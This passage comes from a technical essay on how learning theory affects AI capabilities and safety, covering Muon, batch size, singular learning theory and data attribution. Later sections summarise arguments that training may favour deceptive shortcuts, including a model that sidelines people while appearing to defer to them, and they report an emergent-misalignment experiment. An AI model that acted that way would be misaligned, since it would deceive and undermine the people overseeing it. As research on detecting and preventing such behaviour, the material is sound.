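
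Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the one that needs 20% more examples than a small batch, whereas the 2018 definition allows 100% more. In the table above, the 20% point is a batch of 200, a fifth of the 2018 value. Papers can therefore report different critical batch sizes for the same underlying curve.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows how researchers use the newer results. It applies the formula

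B* = 22.91 · D^0.47

where B* and D, the amount of training text, are both in tokens. The formula gives about 3.4 million for 100 billion tokens. The researchers subtract 20% for safety and round down to a power of two, which leaves about 2.1 million. For the 10 trillion tokens of Kakao's large model, the formula gives about 30 million, close to the 32 million that Kakao used. But this extends the formula far beyond the runs it came from, and Kim and colleagues chose the batch to keep their chips busy. They consider the research on batch size too contradictory to rely on, since some groups find that the critical size depends on the amount of text and others that it depends on the loss.

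A developer who changes the batch size also has to adjust the learning rate. Theorists who model training as a continuous random process predict that the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size for plain gradient descent, and in proportion to the square root of the batch size for Adam. The square-root rule was a good starting point for Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), who found in their tuning runs that it needed a small correction (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*).

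#### How much it sped up AI

The time-shift formula doesn't apply to the critical batch size, because a larger batch saves time by using more compute. It lets a developer use more chips on one run, and so train a larger model before a deadline. In the blog post *How AI training scales* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, who all later co-founded Anthropic, acknowledged that this affects how fast AI capabilities can progress, and took it as a reason to hurry with safety research.

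The theory probably made only a modest difference. Other groups had already trained image classifiers with batches of up to 64,000, and another team was running careful experiments on the same question at the time. Developers could also have kept raising the batch size until it stopped helping. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that some developers have changed the batch size during large training runs but haven't disclosed the principles behind their schedules. It is therefore hard to tell how much those schedules are still based on the 2018 theory.

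The blog post also proposed informing policy by using measures like the noise scale to predict features of future AI systems. For instance, harder tasks tend to have noisier gradients, so training on them should be easier to spread across many chips. This might help forecast how large training runs will become, but it doesn't predict how the resulting models will behave.

### Muon

Adam adjusts each weight separately, based on the recent size of that weight's gradient. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in late 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. Tao and colleagues describe a case where this difference matters. Engineers can split one wide component of a network into several narrow ones and add up their outputs without changing what the network computes. If both versions start with matching weights and settings, AdamW trains them in the same way, but Muon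 generally doesn't.

#### How it orthogonalizes an update

Muon first averages a matrix's recent gradients into a matrix M. Any matrix can be written as

M = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are independent input patterns, the columns of U are the output patterns they produce, and S lists the strength of each pair, called its singular value. Usually a few pairs are strong and the rest are weak. Muon orthogonalizes the matrix, which means it sets all the strengths to about 1, so the update is roughly UVᵀ.

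Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial that pushes every singular value towards 1. A simple polynomial that does this is

x → 1.5x − 0.5x³

Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then almost exactly 1. The matrix version needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly. Muon uses a longer polynomial, tuned to get close enough to 1 in five rounds. Muon updates only the hidden matrices, while AdamW updates the embeddings and most other weights.

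#### The steepest-descent argument

Plain gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given length. Measuring a step's size differently changes which step is best. The spectral norm measures a matrix by the most it can stretch any input. If a step's spectral norm can't exceed η, the step can move by up to η along every pair of patterns at once. Each of these moves lowers the loss, so the best step moves the full η along every pair, which gives −ηUVᵀ.

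Suppose a gradient has two pairs of patterns with strengths 10 and 0.1. An ordinary step of length 1 moves about 1 along the strong pair and 0.01 along the weak one, while Muon moves 1 along both. For very small steps, this lowers the loss only 1% faster, because the weak pair contributes little. The hope is that weak pairs carry rare but useful patterns that ordinary gradient descent would take far longer to learn.

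The spectral norm is a sensible limit because it bounds how much a layer's output can change in one step. μP was motivated by the same concern, and in 2023 Yang, Simon and Bernstein restated it as a condition on spectral norms. In September 2024, Bernstein and Newhouse showed that a simplified form of Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, is steepest descent under the spectral norm, and suggested computing the update by repeated multiplication. Both then worked with Jordan on Muon, which the team refined in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The argument came before the method, though only by weeks, and the team settled many of the details by experiment.

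But the argument shows only that Muon's step is the best one under a particular limit, not that this limit makes training faster overall. Simon and colleagues call Muon theoretically motivated but list it as an open question why Muon and Adam beat plain gradient descent on language models.

#### How much compute it saves

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reported that Muon needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. The researchers had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates to make Muon work well in larger models.

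*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, by Wen and colleagues (2025), found much smaller gains. They tuned each optimizer carefully and compared the models at the end of training, because rankings can change as the learning rate falls. The best matrix-based optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They argue that many earlier claims relied on a poorly tuned AdamW. The time-shift formula, with effective compute growing 15x a year, gives these limits:

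| Evidence | Compute needed falls by a factor of | Time gained at most |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's comparison | 1.9 | 2.9 months |
| Controlled comparison, 100 million parameters | 1.4 | 1.5 months |
| Controlled comparison, 1.2 billion parameters | 1.1 | 13 days |

Developers have recently used Muon to train very large models. Moonshot used a modified version for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and Kim and colleagues used Muon for Kakao's 155-billion-parameter model. These runs show that Muon works at this scale, but not how much longer AdamW would have taken. Finding out would require a second full-size run, which few developers would pay for.

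The lower figures seem more reliable, since Wen and colleagues took more care to make the comparison with AdamW fair. If the gain keeps shrinking as models grow, even 13 days could be too high for the largest models. Still, companies with a lot of money at stake have chosen Muon, which suggests they find it useful. Without Muon, developers could have used alternatives such as SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo that did about as well in the controlled comparison. They would probably still have obtained part of the gain, though perhaps with more computation per step.

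Even so, Muon is a fairly clear case of spillover, because theorists suggested its central step and large developers use it. It has no evident safety use. If it does help models learn rare patterns sooner, someone should check whether those patterns include rare bad behaviour, which comparing average losses would hardly reveal.

### The edge of stability

When researchers train a network on the whole dataset at every step, its sharpness settles near the stability limit of 2/η, which is 20 for a learning rate η of 0.1. At a sharpness of 19, each step crosses the valley and ends 10% closer to the bottom, but at 21 it ends 10% farther away. After 25 steps at 21, the distance is about 11 times as large, and it would keep growing if the valley's shape stayed fixed.

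The curvature of a real loss landscape changes from place to place, and this is what prevents the explosion. A model with only two weights shows how:

L = ½yx² − ay

Here x is the position across the valley, y is the valley's sharpness, and a is a small positive constant that stands for whatever makes networks sharper as they learn. Each step of gradient descent changes y by η(a − ½x²). At first x is close to zero, so y rises. When y passes 2/η, x swings from side to side by growing amounts. Eventually ½x² exceeds a, so y falls. Once y is below 2/η, the swings shrink and the cycle restarts. On average x² is 2a, and y hovers around 2/η.

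Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the same mechanism works in general, through the third derivatives of the loss. Cohen and colleagues (2025) then found a way to predict the path of a whole training run without following every swing. For a single unstable direction, their smooth path is

dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇λ

where λ is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The last term pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Nobody has to fit σ² to the data, because only one value keeps the sharpness at 2/η. In the two-weight model, that value is 2a.

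Simon and colleagues, including Cohen, report that these predictions closely match the paths of realistic networks for several optimizers. The theory also explains how training can progress even though the loss sometimes rises, and how the learning rate affects more than the speed of training. Doubling the learning rate halves the limit on sharpness, which steers the network to a flatter region.

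#### Why few people use it

The theory covers training on the whole dataset at once, while developers of language models use small random batches. Extending it fully to those is still an open problem. It also doesn't explain why sharpness rises. Following the smooth path takes more computation than an ordinary run, because it requires repeatedly measuring the sharpness and how it changes.

There is little sign that the theory has changed how developers train large models. Kakao chose its learning rate by trying several on smaller models, and Merrill and colleagues adapted an existing learning rate with the square-root rule. The theory may still help engineers understand why a run becomes unstable, but that benefit is hard to measure.

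Nobody can fully explain why Muon works, but developers use it because it is easy to try and seems to save compute. Cohen and colleagues can predict full-batch training in detail, but their predictions give engineers no obvious reason to do anything differently. Spillover therefore depends less on how well a theory predicts training than on whether it suggests an easy change to the training recipe.

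The same gap limits the theory's value for safety. Low spillover is a reason to fund a theory as safety work only if it also helps with safety, and no safety test or audit appears to rely on this theory. The learning rate could well influence what a model learns, since it affects which solution training reaches. But Simon and colleagues say it is still unknown how the push towards flatter regions affects a network's features, or why it sometimes improves performance on new data. Researchers could start by training copies of one network at different learning rates, checking that their sharpness differs as predicted, and testing whether they also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

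## Singular learning theory as a safety research programme

Most of the results above came from people who wanted to train networks better or to explain how training works. Researchers on singular learning theory say they are doing it for safety. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory for more than two decades as a branch of Bayesian statistics. Timaeus, a research organisation whose staff include Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, applies it to neural networks. Its researchers hope to learn how training data determine what a network becomes, and then to choose the data accordingly.

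### Why many weight settings give the same function

The two-weight network from the first section outputs a·b·x. If the right answer is 6x, then a = 2 and b = 3 works, as does a = 1 and b = 6, or any other pair on the curve ab = 6. The network has two weights, but the data constrain them in only one direction, the one that leads off the curve. Larger networks have the same freedom in many places. For example, with a common type of neuron, doubling the input weights and halving the output weights doesn't change the network's output.

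Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a first-order effect on those predictions. Many classical theorems assume regularity. Neural networks violate both conditions, so they are singular.

The amount of freedom also varies from one solution to another, and the local learning coefficient, written λ, measures it. Take a trained network and consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of its own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the loss rises as u² in some direction, the allowed range of u is proportional to ε^(1/2), so that direction adds 1/2 to λ. If it rises only as u⁴, the direction adds 1/4, and a completely free direction adds nothing. (Directions can also interact, and then λ is harder to work out.)

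In Filan's 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives the example of a network with ten weights. If the loss near one solution is a sum of ten squares, λ is 5. If it is a sum of eight, the weights can move in two directions without changing the loss, and λ is 4. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that fewer things have to be exactly right for it to work.

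### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible setting a probability and shifts that probability towards the settings that predicted the data well. After n examples, the probability of a region of weights is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe showed that, for large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss of the best weights in the region, λ is their local learning coefficient, and the logarithm is natural.

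A rough argument explains the formula. After n examples, a setting whose loss exceeds the lowest loss by much more than 1/n has almost no probability left. The remaining settings therefore fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and each has a weight of about e^(−nL). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n.

The posterior concentrates in the region with the lower F. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.51 and λ = 10, and a more accurate but more complex one has L = 0.50 and λ = 50.

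| Examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 579 | 845 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,461 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 51,115 | 50,576 | Complex |

The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n, so with enough data the learner favours the more accurate solution even though it is more complex. The preference switches at about 42,600 examples. At 42,000 examples the learner favours the simple solution by about 340 to 1, and at 43,000 it favours the complex one by about 25 to 1. Physicists call such a sudden change a phase transition. If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the learner prefers the one with the lower λ however much data there is.

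### How researchers estimate the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in a space of a million dimensions directly, so researchers disturb the network and watch what happens to the loss. They start from the trained weights and run gradient descent with random noise added at every step and a gentle pull back towards the start. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The estimate is

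λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the noisy run − loss of the trained weights)

where β controls the noise, and a larger β means less of it. The weights wander a long way in shallow directions and only a little in steep ones. As a result, each direction with a quadratic loss adds the same average amount, 1/(2nβ), however steep it is. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 per constrained direction, as the definition of λ requires.

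Researchers can check such estimates only on networks whose true λ they know, and there are few of these. Miki Aoyagi derived the values for deep linear networks, and two of Murfet's colleagues then got fairly accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. Murfet told Filan that the group had "basically no idea" whether the absolute values were right for language models. They were more confident in changes in the estimate during training.

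### Stages of learning in small models

The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will jump from simpler to more complex solutions as data accumulate, and researchers have confirmed this in small models. Timaeus and its collaborators looked for similar jumps in ordinary training, which is a different process. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with 3 million parameters and used the estimated coefficient to divide its training into four or five stages, most of which are hard to see in the loss curve. The model first learned pairs of adjacent tokens, then longer phrases, and then how to copy patterns from earlier in the text. Murfet said that preliminary results on GPT-2 Small, a much larger model, looked broadly similar.

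He also suggested why the loss curves of large models look smooth. A large model learns many things at once, so when one ability plateaus, the loss keeps falling as others improve. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a smooth curve is no longer evidence against it. Murfet said in the same interview that it was still unclear whether phase transitions matter in very large models.

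Carroll and colleagues (2025) found a closer match to the table above. They trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The transformers first approached a general method with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to one that relied on memorised problems and had a higher coefficient. The formula predicts this order if training steps are treated as examples. Here the simpler solution was the one that generalised, so simplicity isn't necessarily a danger.

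### Susceptibilities and choosing data

The local learning coefficient is a single number, and it can't show which data a part of the network depends on. For that, Timaeus uses susceptibilities. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a small push, such as how much a magnet's strength changes in a weak magnetic field. Here the push is a small change in the training data. For a component C, such as one attention head, and a token y that follows the text x, the susceptibility is

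χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Researchers make many noisy copies of the component's weights and leave the rest of the network alone. For each copy, φ is the rise in the overall loss, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token and L is the average loss on all tokens. The covariance shows whether φ and ℓ − L rise and fall together. The minus sign is there because giving a token more weight makes copies that do badly on it less probable. With this formula, researchers can predict how a component would respond to more data of some kind without retraining the network. (A related tool, the Bayesian influence function, does the same for a model's predictions instead of its parts.)

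*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) sorted tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 interpretable groups. Of these, 50.8% matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool that works completely differently. The same groups held together in susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect real structure in what models learn.

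#### Steering what a network learns

If a table of susceptibilities shows how the network responds to each change in the data, inverting the table shows which change would produce a desired response. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tested this idea on two problems.

The first was the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continue repeated text. After "the cat ... the", for example, it predicts "cat". Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to pick out the tokens most closely tied to this circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They multiplied those tokens' training weight by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. At 0, the circuit almost never formed. At 2 or 4, it formed earlier and more strongly, and models trained at 4 often had three induction heads, where the unmodified ones usually had one. A model can be expected to learn less copying when training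 ignores the copied text, so the more interesting result is that susceptibilities picked out the right tokens automatically.

The other problem is closer to a safety question. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses was properly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as "))((". A model could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just checking that the two counts were equal. The excluded strings show which rule a model has learned, because a model that only counts gets them all wrong.

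Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in models that had learned each of the two rules and looked for strings that affected the two groups of models differently. They generated more strings of those kinds, added them to the training data and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

| Added strings | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.310 |
| Correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end | 0.004 |
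| Two too many of one kind, with closing parentheses ahead for most of the string | 0.497 |

Both rules reject all the added strings, so the strings contained no direct information about which rule was correct. Adding them still changed which rule the models learned. A developer has a similar problem if an honest model and a deceptive one would both perform perfectly in training.

But the results are less encouraging in the direction a developer would care about. The first set of strings eliminated the nesting rule, while the second only raised the mean accuracy to about a half. The second set also worked for a different reason than Wang and Murfet intended. They had designed it to make the counting rule more complex, but the estimated coefficient fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting. They suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the theory, which describes small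 changes. The method also requires example models that have learned each solution, and a developer worried about deception may have no confirmed deceptive model to measure.

#### The largest models tested

The retraining experiments above used very small models, but researchers have also tried these methods on bigger ones. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) lists applications to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. The reward model work comes from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which applies susceptibilities to the problem of bias in such models. Kakao's model, described earlier, is about 17 times larger than this reward model.

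### The argument that data may favour unsafe solutions

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the free energy formula to argue that developers could specify good behaviour perfectly and still not get it. Like Hoogland's talk, it starts from the fact that most alignment methods work by changing the training data. The data shape a network's internal structure, which then determines how the network behaves in new situations. Nobody understands either step well, and tests can't distinguish two models that behave differently only in situations the tests leave out.

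Suppose the intended behaviour has a lower training loss than any other. It could still have a high λ, because it may involve many exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A shortcut that complies on most training inputs could have a slightly higher loss but a much lower λ. The free energy table shows such a case, in which a learner with 10,000 examples strongly favours the shortcut.

More data would eventually correct this, but rare failures need the most. In the second section's example of a rare failure, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. If the two coefficients are still 10 and 50, the learner needs about 72 million examples before it prefers the solution without the flaw, compared with 42,600 in the original example.

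Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that some dangerous tendencies may be deeply rooted in the data because they are useful for many purposes. For instance, gaining resources helps with almost any goal. A very capable model might also learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and sideline them while appearing to defer to them. Safety training, by contrast, is easy to undo, which suggests that its effects are shallow. They also worry that compressing a model to cut its running costs might bring a shortcut back, because compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

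The formula shows that this could happen, but no one has tested whether it does by measuring λ for an honest and a deceptive version of the same language model. Honesty could turn out to be simpler, since a deceptive model has to represent both what is true and the false version it presents. Murfet has also warned against assuming that a low λ means a short description. In an example he studied with simple computer programs, the theory favoured programs that still worked when something went wrong, even if they were longer. Older arguments that training will favour harmful goals because they are short to describe therefore don't carry over directly, though he thinks the concern behind them may still be justified.

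Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also admit it's quite plausible that nobody will ever understand networks well enough for this approach to work. They answer that other scientific problems once looked just as hopeless.

### Objections to the theory

#### Bayesian learning is not gradient descent

A Bayesian learner compares all weight settings at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from a random start. That path may never come near the most probable solution.

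Researchers in the field accept this. Wang and Murfet call the link between the two processes a hypothesis, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the connection to stages of ordinary training as conjectural. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives one practical answer, which is to treat the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as its own small Bayesian model. Researchers can then apply the theory to the network they actually have, but this only describes the network at that point and doesn't predict where gradient descent will go next.

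The same objection came up in May 2026 in the discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan's partial retraction. A defender of the theory predicted that the Bayesian probabilities of different regions would explain much of where training goes, but said this work was still to be done. They also conceded that the theory shows only that very large models can generalise well, not why they do.

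The parentheses experiment is the best evidence for the defender's prediction, because Wang and Murfet used a Bayesian calculation to choose the data and then trained the models in the ordinary way. Together with the regression experiment, it suggests that the two processes are related in small networks, but whether this holds for large ones is an open question.

#### The leading terms may not dominate

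Watanabe's formula keeps only the terms that matter most when the number of data points is very large. A critic in the discussion under Chan's post found this a strange setting for studying generalisation, which means guessing correctly from limited data. The defender replied that physicists and statisticians routinely use such approximations successfully, that Watanabe's textbooks contain examples with modest amounts of data, and that only experiments can show where the formula works. The critic answered that people could also work out some cases on paper, and guessed that networks already generalise correctly with too little data for the leading terms to dominate.

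Suppose the loss in one direction is ½hu², where h is the curvature, and the prior on u is a standard normal distribution, which puts u roughly between −1 and 1 before any data are seen. This direction adds exactly ½ log(1 + nh) to the free energy, while Watanabe's formula gives ½ log n. With 100,000 examples and a curvature of 1, both give 5.8. If the curvature is one in a million, the true figure is 0.05, but the formula still gives 5.8. The formula becomes accurate for this direction only when n is far above a million. A network could have a huge number of these nearly flat directions, in which case the formula would badly overstate the solution's complexity.

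The critic also said that they and Dmitry Vaintrob, another researcher on this subject, could probably prove a result about generalisation that doesn't involve local geometry, though they hadn't published it. A fuller version of this criticism uses two cases that theorists can solve. In the first, a network learns to add numbers on a clock face, and the leading part of the free energy comes from how the weights are spread over many neurons, not from the shape of the loss around a single solution. The second is writing one large matrix as the product of two smaller ones. The theory works if some patterns in the matrix are strong and the rest are exactly zero, but in trained networks the strengths tend to fall off gradually, and the formula then gives the wrong growth rate.

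Ji and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Its curvatures had no gap between large and small values. Their estimate of λ from the curvatures roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in the setting that stands for the amount of data. If λ were well defined at this scale, the estimate should level off as that setting increases.

These critics admire much of Timaeus's work on susceptibilities, but think it relies on ordinary statistical physics and would be just as good without the theory of singularities. A safety funder might not mind, as long as the measurements are useful. *You Are What You Eat* is more vulnerable to this criticism, because its argument uses the formula itself to compare solutions.

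#### The estimator may measure something else

The critic who commented on Chan's post also suspected that the usual estimates might not be close to the true coefficient. The results on deep linear networks are reassuring, but those networks are simpler than language models in relevant ways.

Ji and colleagues tested the estimator on Pythia-1B and found that the standard noisy runs moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The runs therefore no longer stayed near the trained network. When they made the pull towards the starting point strong enough to prevent this, the results reflected little except the pull.

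They then used their own method, which allowed only changes that left the predictions almost intact. Within this region, the loss was so close to quadratic that everything beyond ordinary curvature typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%, and researchers could measure the curvature without singular learning theory. However, the standard estimator partly tracked when the model learned to represent how far back the last open bracket was, which the local measurements missed. The estimator may therefore be useful even if it doesn't measure the local learning coefficient.

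Ji and colleagues also tested whether these measurements can show which parts of a network carry out a task. They identified the components that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets by removing parts of the network and seeing what broke, then followed all of the model's 144 components through 154 saved stages of training. Changes in a component's total curvature had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much its removal mattered. The correlation was still 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the typical component's importance instead of its own, so most of it came from a trend shared by the whole model.

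At the end of training, the ranking of components by estimated coefficient had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking obtained by removing them. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The test covered only one model and one simple task, but an auditor trying to find the source of a bad behaviour would need a much more reliable measure.

### What Murfet has said about spillover

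Murfet has been unusually frank that his own research could speed up AI. In an online comment, he wrote that a better understanding of scaling laws could raise scaling exponents (see the section on scaling laws) or let developers give smaller systems abilities such as learning from examples in the prompt. He expected the same understanding to help safety if, as he suspected, scaling laws reflect the order in which networks acquire internal structures.

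He decided to go ahead because he thinks alignment needs new theory more than capabilities research does. "We do not know enough to get to alignment," he wrote, but he thought developers probably knew enough to build human-level AI without new theory. In that case, theory adds little to the danger and might supply something safety research lacks. He told Filan that he would have to reconsider if progress in capabilities stalled and theory looked likely to restart it.

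He also said that his group favours work that seems to help alignment much more than capabilities, but that he had no systematic way of judging this. Theory is especially hard to judge because a single breakthrough can suddenly explain many things. His plan to reconsider if progress stalls also has a weakness, because laboratories could still use everything the group had already published.

There seems to be no documented case so far of singular learning theory making a leading model cheaper or more capable, so its known effect on capabilities is well below that of μP and the Chinchilla scaling law. Its measurements also add to the cost of a training run. But there is also no documented case of a developer using the theory to make a released model safer, and the methods may have had little effect on capabilities mainly because they don't work well enough at scale yet.

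If they do start to work, spillover would probably come through the choice of training data. Wang and Murfet made a small model learn to copy patterns sooner, and a company could use the same method to speed up the learning of more valuable skills. Choosing between solutions that fit the training data equally well, as in the parentheses experiment, seems less likely to spill over because it can't lower the training loss. But a model that learns the intended rule instead of a shortcut will also make fewer mistakes on new problems, which customers would pay for.

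## Tracing model behaviour back to training data

Data attribution is the attempt to estimate how each piece of training data affects a model, which anyone who wants to shape a model through its data needs to know. Simon and colleagues count it among the practical benefits of theory. AISI treats nearly the same problem as safety research and asks theorists what change in the data would produce a desired change in behaviour. Both descriptions fit, because researchers can use the same formula to look for the examples behind a harmful answer or for the documents that would raise a model's exam score.

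### The influence function

The direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for each of a billion documents is infeasible. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the already trained model. They come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

Suppose the training loss counts example i with importance β, which is normally 1. Let φ be any output of the model that we care about. The influence of the example is the rate at which φ changes when β increases and the model settles into its new best weights:

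IF(i, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, so −∇ℓᵢ is the direction in which training on that example moves the weights. H is the Hessian, a table of the curvatures of the total training loss. Multiplying −∇ℓᵢ by H⁻¹ gives how far the weights move, which is farther in directions where the loss curves less. ∇φ converts that movement into a change in the output.

A model with one weight shows how this works. It predicts y = wx, and its loss on each point is ½(wx − y)². The training data are (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and the best fit is w = 1. The curvature is the sum of the squared x values, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. If φ is the prediction at x = 7, then ∇φ = 7, and the influence of each point is −7/14 times the gradient of its loss. Removing a point lowers its importance from 1 to 0, so the estimated new prediction is the original prediction of 7 minus the point's influence.

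| Training point | Gradient | Influence | Estimated prediction without it | Actual prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −2 | +1 | 6 | 5.92 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | −1 | 8 | 8.40 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The estimates are slightly off because removing a point also changes the curvature, which the formula holds fixed. The third point already lies on the line, so it has no influence.

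Only ∇φ in the formula depends on the behaviour being traced. A researcher could set φ to the loss on a maths question or to the probability of an insult, and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. In a model with billions of weights, two choices of φ can produce completely different rankings of the training examples, whereas with a single weight, changing φ can only rescale the examples' scores or reverse their ranking.

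### Making the estimate affordable

The Hessian of a model with 125 million weights has about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, which makes it far too large to invert. The formula also requires a true minimum of the loss with upward curvature in every direction, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026) that neural networks usually violate this condition. The loss has no curvature along the free directions described in the previous section, so the Hessian has no inverse. Researchers usually fix this by adding a small constant to every curvature, but the result then no longer quite estimates the effect of removing the example and retraining. EK-FAC, a common approximation, also treats each layer separately and builds that layer's share of the Hessian from two smaller matrices.

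TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, takes a shortcut from the theory of infinitely wide networks. In the lazy regime, the network's output is nearly linear in its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + ∇f(x; θ*)·(θ − θ*)

The gradients are the features of this linear model, and influence is easy to calculate for linear models. The calculation depends on two examples only through the dot product of their gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel. A random projection can compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving these dot products. With 4,000 numbers per gradient, the matrix to invert has only 16 million entries.

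Chan had complained that the lazy regime describes real training poorly. TRAK relies on a much weaker assumption, that the approximation holds close to the weights training has already found. But theory wasn't indispensable here. A cruder method from 2020, which ignores curvature and just compares gradients, did almost as well as EK-FAC in some of the experiments below.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They make many noisy copies of the trained network, as in the susceptibility method, and calculate

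BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

If the copies that do badly on example i also tend to have a high φ, giving that example more importance will lower φ. With a flat prior, this method again gives exactly +1, −1 and 0 in the regression above. In a neural network, it can also pick up effects that a straight-line approximation misses. But it depends on the same kind of noisy run that Ji and colleagues found drifted too far from a billion-parameter model, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is the method's main weakness.

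### How accurate the estimates are

The standard test is to retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and check whether the estimates predicted the results. When Kreer and colleagues ran this test on small image classifiers, their Bayesian method and EK-FAC did about equally well, and both beat TRAK and plain gradient comparison. On a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. On the largest models they tried, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a job with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, but they didn't test accuracy there because retraining those models would have taken too much compute.

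In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC. They read the top-ranked examples and, in Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, surface features of the text seemed to matter more than its meaning. Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that state a given fact. In Ruis and colleagues' tests of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, the documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. The results on facts are hard to interpret, because a model may have learned a fact from documents that never state it outright.

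Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that deals with this problem. They trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without any sentences that used a certain grammatical construction or related to a certain fact. If only the first model learned the construction or fact, those sentences must have taught it, so a good tracing method should rank them highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the construction or fact. Results also varied with what was being learned, the size of the model and the method. They used GPT-2-type models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so an auditor of a much larger model shouldn't assume that the top-ranked examples include the cause.

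### Finding the data behind unwanted behaviour

The most practical test of attribution for safety is to remove the data it identifies and see whether the behaviour goes away. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability.

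Coalson and colleagues then looked at individual tokens. Common words and isolated odd tokens had inflated the scores of many harmless documents. After correcting for this, they trained models to avoid about 2% of the tokens. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether this works on a different body of text, or whether a classifier of toxic tokens that needs little compute would have done as well.

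#### Bad advice that spreads

Other researchers have used attribution to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly in unrelated situations. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model grade the answers. For φ, they contrasted the harmful answers with the harmless ones so that features common to both, such as being in English, would cancel out. They used several methods to choose a fifth of the training examples to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each method.

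| Examples removed | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Fifth rated most harmful by a safety classifier | little change |
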